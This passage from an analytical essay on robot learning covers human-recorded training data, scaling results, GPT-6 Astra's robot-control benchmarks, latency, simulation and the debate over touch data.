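Companies have since found ways to record people without using a robot. Generalist, a robotics company, has people wear pincers that capture their movements and what they see, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a collection of 270,000 hours in November 2025, and by April 2026 the company had over half a million. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of data from handheld devices.

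Demand for data is growing too. *机器人开始“补脑”，卡在数据和算力上* (郑, 2026) quotes an analyst who heard from the founder of a data-collection company that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic want about a million hours of data now and will want over ten million next year. The founder sells such data, so the forecast may be too high.

| Recordings | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's 2025 article | About 9,000 | 1 |
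| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Over 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 |
| Reported demand, 2026 | About 1 million | 114 |
| Forecast demand, 2027 | Over 10 million | 1,140 |
| Goldberg's target | 877 million | 100,000 |

The gap, measured in hours, shrank from 100,000-fold to less than 2,000-fold within a year. This comparison overstates how much the newer collections narrowed the gap, because Goldberg was counting video combined with a robot's motor commands, which recordings of people don't include.

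Paying people to close the rest of the gap would be expensive but not absurd. At $20 an hour, 877 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion in wages. For comparison, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026. He also reports Goldberg's complaint that eight hours of this tedious work produce only eight hours of data. Developers could collect text almost for free because people had already written it for other reasons.

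Hours of reading may also be the wrong measure of how much practice a robot needs. Nobody has shown that a robot must handle objects for as long as a person would take to read a language model's training text, and a child can fold a shirt after less than ten years of handling objects.

### What more recordings have achieved

Generalist fitted a scaling law to its results:

*L = (D_c / D)^α*

L is the model's error in predicting the next action on a given set of tasks. D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, the first stage of training, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, each doubling of the number of recordings reduces the error by the same percentage. Success rates on real robots also rose with more recordings.

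*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found a similar trend with data from real robots. Its model's success rates kept rising as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

More training data helped only if the model was big enough. Generalist's models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 7 billion kept getting better.

Generalist said in November 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data", yet it nearly doubled its own collection of recordings over the next five months. To show how much the recordings help, the table compares Generalist's newer model, GEN-1, with the earlier GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that learned each task without pretraining.

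| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Pretraining on recordings of people raised the average success rate by 45 percentage points. GEN-1 then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task, so these recordings can replace much of the expensive teleoperation.

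The further rise from 64 to 99 per cent has several causes that Generalist did not separate. GEN-1 had more recordings, more training compute and better training methods, and it learned from its own trial and error.

The company ran these tests itself and acknowledges that not every task it tried reached 99 per cent. Even that rate may not be good enough for some jobs. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so a robot that worked continuously at 99 per cent would spoil about three boxes an hour. GEN-1 has done better at times, folding more than 200 boxes in a row without help.

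### A few graphics chips or 100,000

Most firms train their robot models with little computing power. In *跑步只是入场券，机器人下一步拼什么？* (刘, 2026), Zhang Jianzhong, the head of the chip company Moore Threads, says that most vision-language-action models have about 7 billion parameters. Many teams train them on a few dozen graphics chips or even a handful. Zhang thinks robot models are at least five years behind language models. He calls data the biggest problem but also wants larger models and clusters of thousands of chips, which his company sells.

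A few firms are working on a much larger scale. 郑 quotes another analyst who says companies outside China already use clusters of nearly 100,000 chips for robot models. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, plans to use up to 100,000 graphics chips from the cloud company Nscale, according to 宋 (2026) in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*.

Generalist's figures suggest that a shortage of recordings limited it more than a shortage of computing power. In late 2025 its system could train on 6.85 years of recordings a day, so one pass through all 270,000 hours of them would have taken about four and a half days. Collecting that much at 10,000 hours a week takes 27 weeks. Training could therefore process recordings about 42 times as fast as people were making them. More chips would still have allowed larger models or more passes through the same data.

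Computing power spent on general training can also reduce the need for robot data. Yu and colleagues attached the same type of action head to six language models with between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters, and trained every head on the same demonstrations. On one set of simulated tasks, the largest model succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time after 50. On a real robot, the largest model plugged in a charger in nine of ten attempts, and the small one in four of ten.

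Ten attempts each is a small sample, and the models differed in more than size. When Yu and colleagues changed the scenes and objects, the largest model still succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time. But a 32-billion-parameter model did worse than a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family, succeeding 22.8 per cent of the time against 29.3 per cent. A model's training before it controls a robot evidently matters as well as its size.

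### Language models that steer robots themselves

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can control a robot arm without an action head. It takes camera images as input and writes out where the gripper should go next. In a widely shared video, it used a cheap arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and improved the picture over five attempts.

Videos like this are poor evidence of what a robot can do reliably. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. Success rates over many trials are more informative, and several groups have now measured them for Astra.

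*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports results on the manipulation tests that Chen, Chen and colleagues published in July in *RoboDojo* (2026). Astra succeeded in 22.48 per cent of 2,100 trials, which placed it above all 40 publicly listed robot models. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88 per cent with the same controls.

Researchers have also tested Astra on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded on 57.1 per cent with the standard budget and 69.2 per cent with ten times that budget, compared with 42.9 per cent for the best specialised model. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026), Astra scored 74.8 per cent on the same tasks when NVIDIA ran it as part of a software agent, while the best specialised model scored 51.0 per cent. 宋 reports that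 Astra's score fell to 66.3 per cent when it produced the movements directly, so the surrounding software added 8.5 points.

Astra did best on tasks that require memory, such as counting or keeping track of a hidden object. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 92.1 per cent of 800 trials. The best model on the public leaderboard, which had learned from demonstrations of these tasks, scored 60.8 per cent. That model's developers report a score of 75.5 per cent with nine times as much training data.

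These results support the view that scale will be enough. Yu and colleagues think Astra's skill comes mainly from its general training rather than robot demonstrations. If so, progress in language models can improve robots even while robot data is scarce. But the tests don't show how much of the improvement over GPT-5.5 came from computing power, methods or data.

On a real robot arm, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, according to 虎嗅's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). This resembles McCarthy's test of running a program slowly, because the puzzle piece lay still while Astra worked out each move. Astra would probably have failed just as often on a faster computer.

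### How much delay can a robot tolerate?

A robot's own computer is fast enough for the models that most firms use. A 7-billion-parameter model performs about 14 billion operations for each token it reads. If a robot's images and instruction came to 1,000 tokens, NVIDIA's Jetson Thor could process them in about 7 milliseconds at its peak rate, within its 130-watt limit. Real programs run well below the peak rate, but processing could take ten times as long and still finish in under a tenth of a second.

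The largest models are hard to fit on a robot. Storing 552 billion parameters takes 276 gigabytes even at four bits each, and Yu and colleagues ran a model of that size on four H200s, which are data-centre chips. It took 216 milliseconds to produce each chunk of movements, compared with 115 for a 2-billion-parameter model on one H200. The delay grew much less than the model's size because only some of the larger model's parameters are active for each token, and because the action head takes about 70 milliseconds whatever the size of the language model.

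On the real robot, the delay rose to 384 milliseconds. Even so, the largest model's successful attempts at plugging in the charger took a median of 114 seconds, compared with 132 for a smaller model that responded faster. The largest model lined up the plug more quickly, which more than made up for its slower computing.

Astra is far slower because it reasons before each move. 虎嗅 gives an average of 18.56 seconds per decision, and one attempt to put a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. Robots loading parts on a BMW production line must place each part within 37 seconds, which is enough time for one such decision but not two. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that 50 trials of direct control used 1.13 billion tokens, or more than 22 million per trial.

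The price may soon stop being a problem. If it falls 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for language models in general, the $55 attempt would cost about 33 cents in two years. The delay may not fall as quickly, because cheaper computing isn't always faster.

Some robot movements can't tolerate delays in control. When someone had Astra control a walking robot directly at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds, according to 虎嗅's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Anthropic pauses the simulator between decisions when it tests language models on robots, because many would otherwise fail only because they react too slowly.

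A practical compromise is to let a small model move the robot while a large one supervises. In one experiment, Astra checked a specialised model's proposed movements, which raised the success rate from 5.83 to 25.83 per cent without new recordings or training. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would probably need a small model on board anyway, in case the internet connection failed.

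### Why walking came before hands

A robot can learn to walk in simulation without anyone steering it. The program tries movements on many simulated copies of the robot at once, and training reinforces those that keep the copies upright and moving forward. If a computer runs 4,000 copies at normal speed, one hour gives the program more than five months of practice without damaging a real robot. Computing power replaces real experience, much as it does for programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves.

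No simulation matches the real world exactly. Researchers compensate by varying the simulated friction, weights and other conditions, so that the real robot is one more variation. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single program on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The program then controlled real robots without further training.

Simulation works much less well for hands. Goldberg explains that handling an object depends on tiny contacts between surfaces, slight bending of materials, and friction that changes with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, whereas a walking robot can often correct a small error with its next step.

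Faster computers alone won't solve this problem, because someone also has to measure those properties or find a method that doesn't need the measurements. The limit here is knowledge of the physical world, which neither Moravec nor McCarthy emphasised.

OpenAI showed in 2018 and 2019 that training in simulation can sometimes work for robot hands. It trained a program this way to turn a block with a robot hand, and later to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. According to 宋, the real hand made mistakes but could carry on even when researchers tied some of its fingers together. However, the work involved one hand and one kind of object at a time, whereas a household robot has to handle thousands of different objects.

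### Can a robot learn touch from video?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that current training methods leave out the most important data, which is data on force and touch. Several companies train humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands. Brooks thinks this can't produce human-like dexterity, because video doesn't record either one. Teleoperation recordings contain little more, since robots' touch sensors are crude and the person steering the robot feels almost nothing.

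He compares this with speech recognition, which succeeded partly because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Speech programs therefore learned from a signal that contained enough information for the task. If hand videos lack the necessary information, collecting ten times as many won't supply it.

Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding towels, where the robot can also see whether it has a proper grip. Holson has proposed harder tests, such as cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

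Recent results suggest that Brooks is partly right. Astra has trouble coordinating the fingers of a robot hand when it turns an object within the hand, and it rarely fitted the puzzle piece. But Yu and colleagues' robot plugged in a charger nine times out of ten using a model with no separate input for touch, so cameras and joint positions can be enough for some delicate work. Generalist's pincers also partly answer Brooks's objection, since the people wearing them can feel what they are doing.

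Data buyers seem to be taking touch more seriously. The analyst quoted by 郑 expects touch recordings to be a major source of growth next year, and expects models that combine vision, touch and language to follow.

Better touch data will require better hands. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). Newman writes that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use. Brooks adds that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, where the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

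Robot bodies also don't get cheaper the way chips do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that physical robots are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so shrinking them might cut their price fourfold at most. Mass production could still lower prices. Gordon Cheng, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, told 刘 that his team once spent five years building a humanoid, while a Chinese factory now completes one every 15 minutes. A cheap humanoid would still be of little use if its fingers wore out quickly.

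### Putting robots to work first

Goldberg proposes to address the data shortage by starting with robots that are useful now. He agrees with Sutton that general learning methods will eventually prevail, and disagrees mainly about how soon. In the meantime, he wants companies to combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test and repair one at a time. These include the Kalman filter that Dickmanns used to keep his van on the Autobahn.

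A robot built this way can become reliable enough to sell, and its work then supplies data for learning new skills. Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Its machines sorted over 100 million packages in four years and together recorded 22 years of data. That is about 520 packages per hour of recording. A machine drops a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps out, so it fails on fewer than one package in a hundred.

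So far, paying for recordings has produced data faster than collecting it from robots doing commercial work. Ambi collected about 900 hours a week on average, less than a tenth of Generalist's 10,000, and nearly all of it shows packages. But Ambi's data is a by-product of sorting that customers pay for, and every recording shows what happened when a real robot touched a real object.

Cheng doubts that robots need such large collections of data. His group tries to make a robot understand the purpose of a task instead of copying each movement. People slice bread in different ways, for example, but they all want slices for a sandwich. In one of his projects, a robot that began learning in the morning could cut bread by the evening. If this approach works for many tasks, better methods will make up for part of the data shortage. However, 刘 gives no success rates for the approach.

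Other people expect large general models to make all this unnecessary. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has said that robots may be able to tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027. OpenAI has reorganised to match this view. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported in November that the company had moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general models began to control robots. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI had earlier favoured models of how the physical world works, such as video generators, but reconsidered after seeing what Astra could do.
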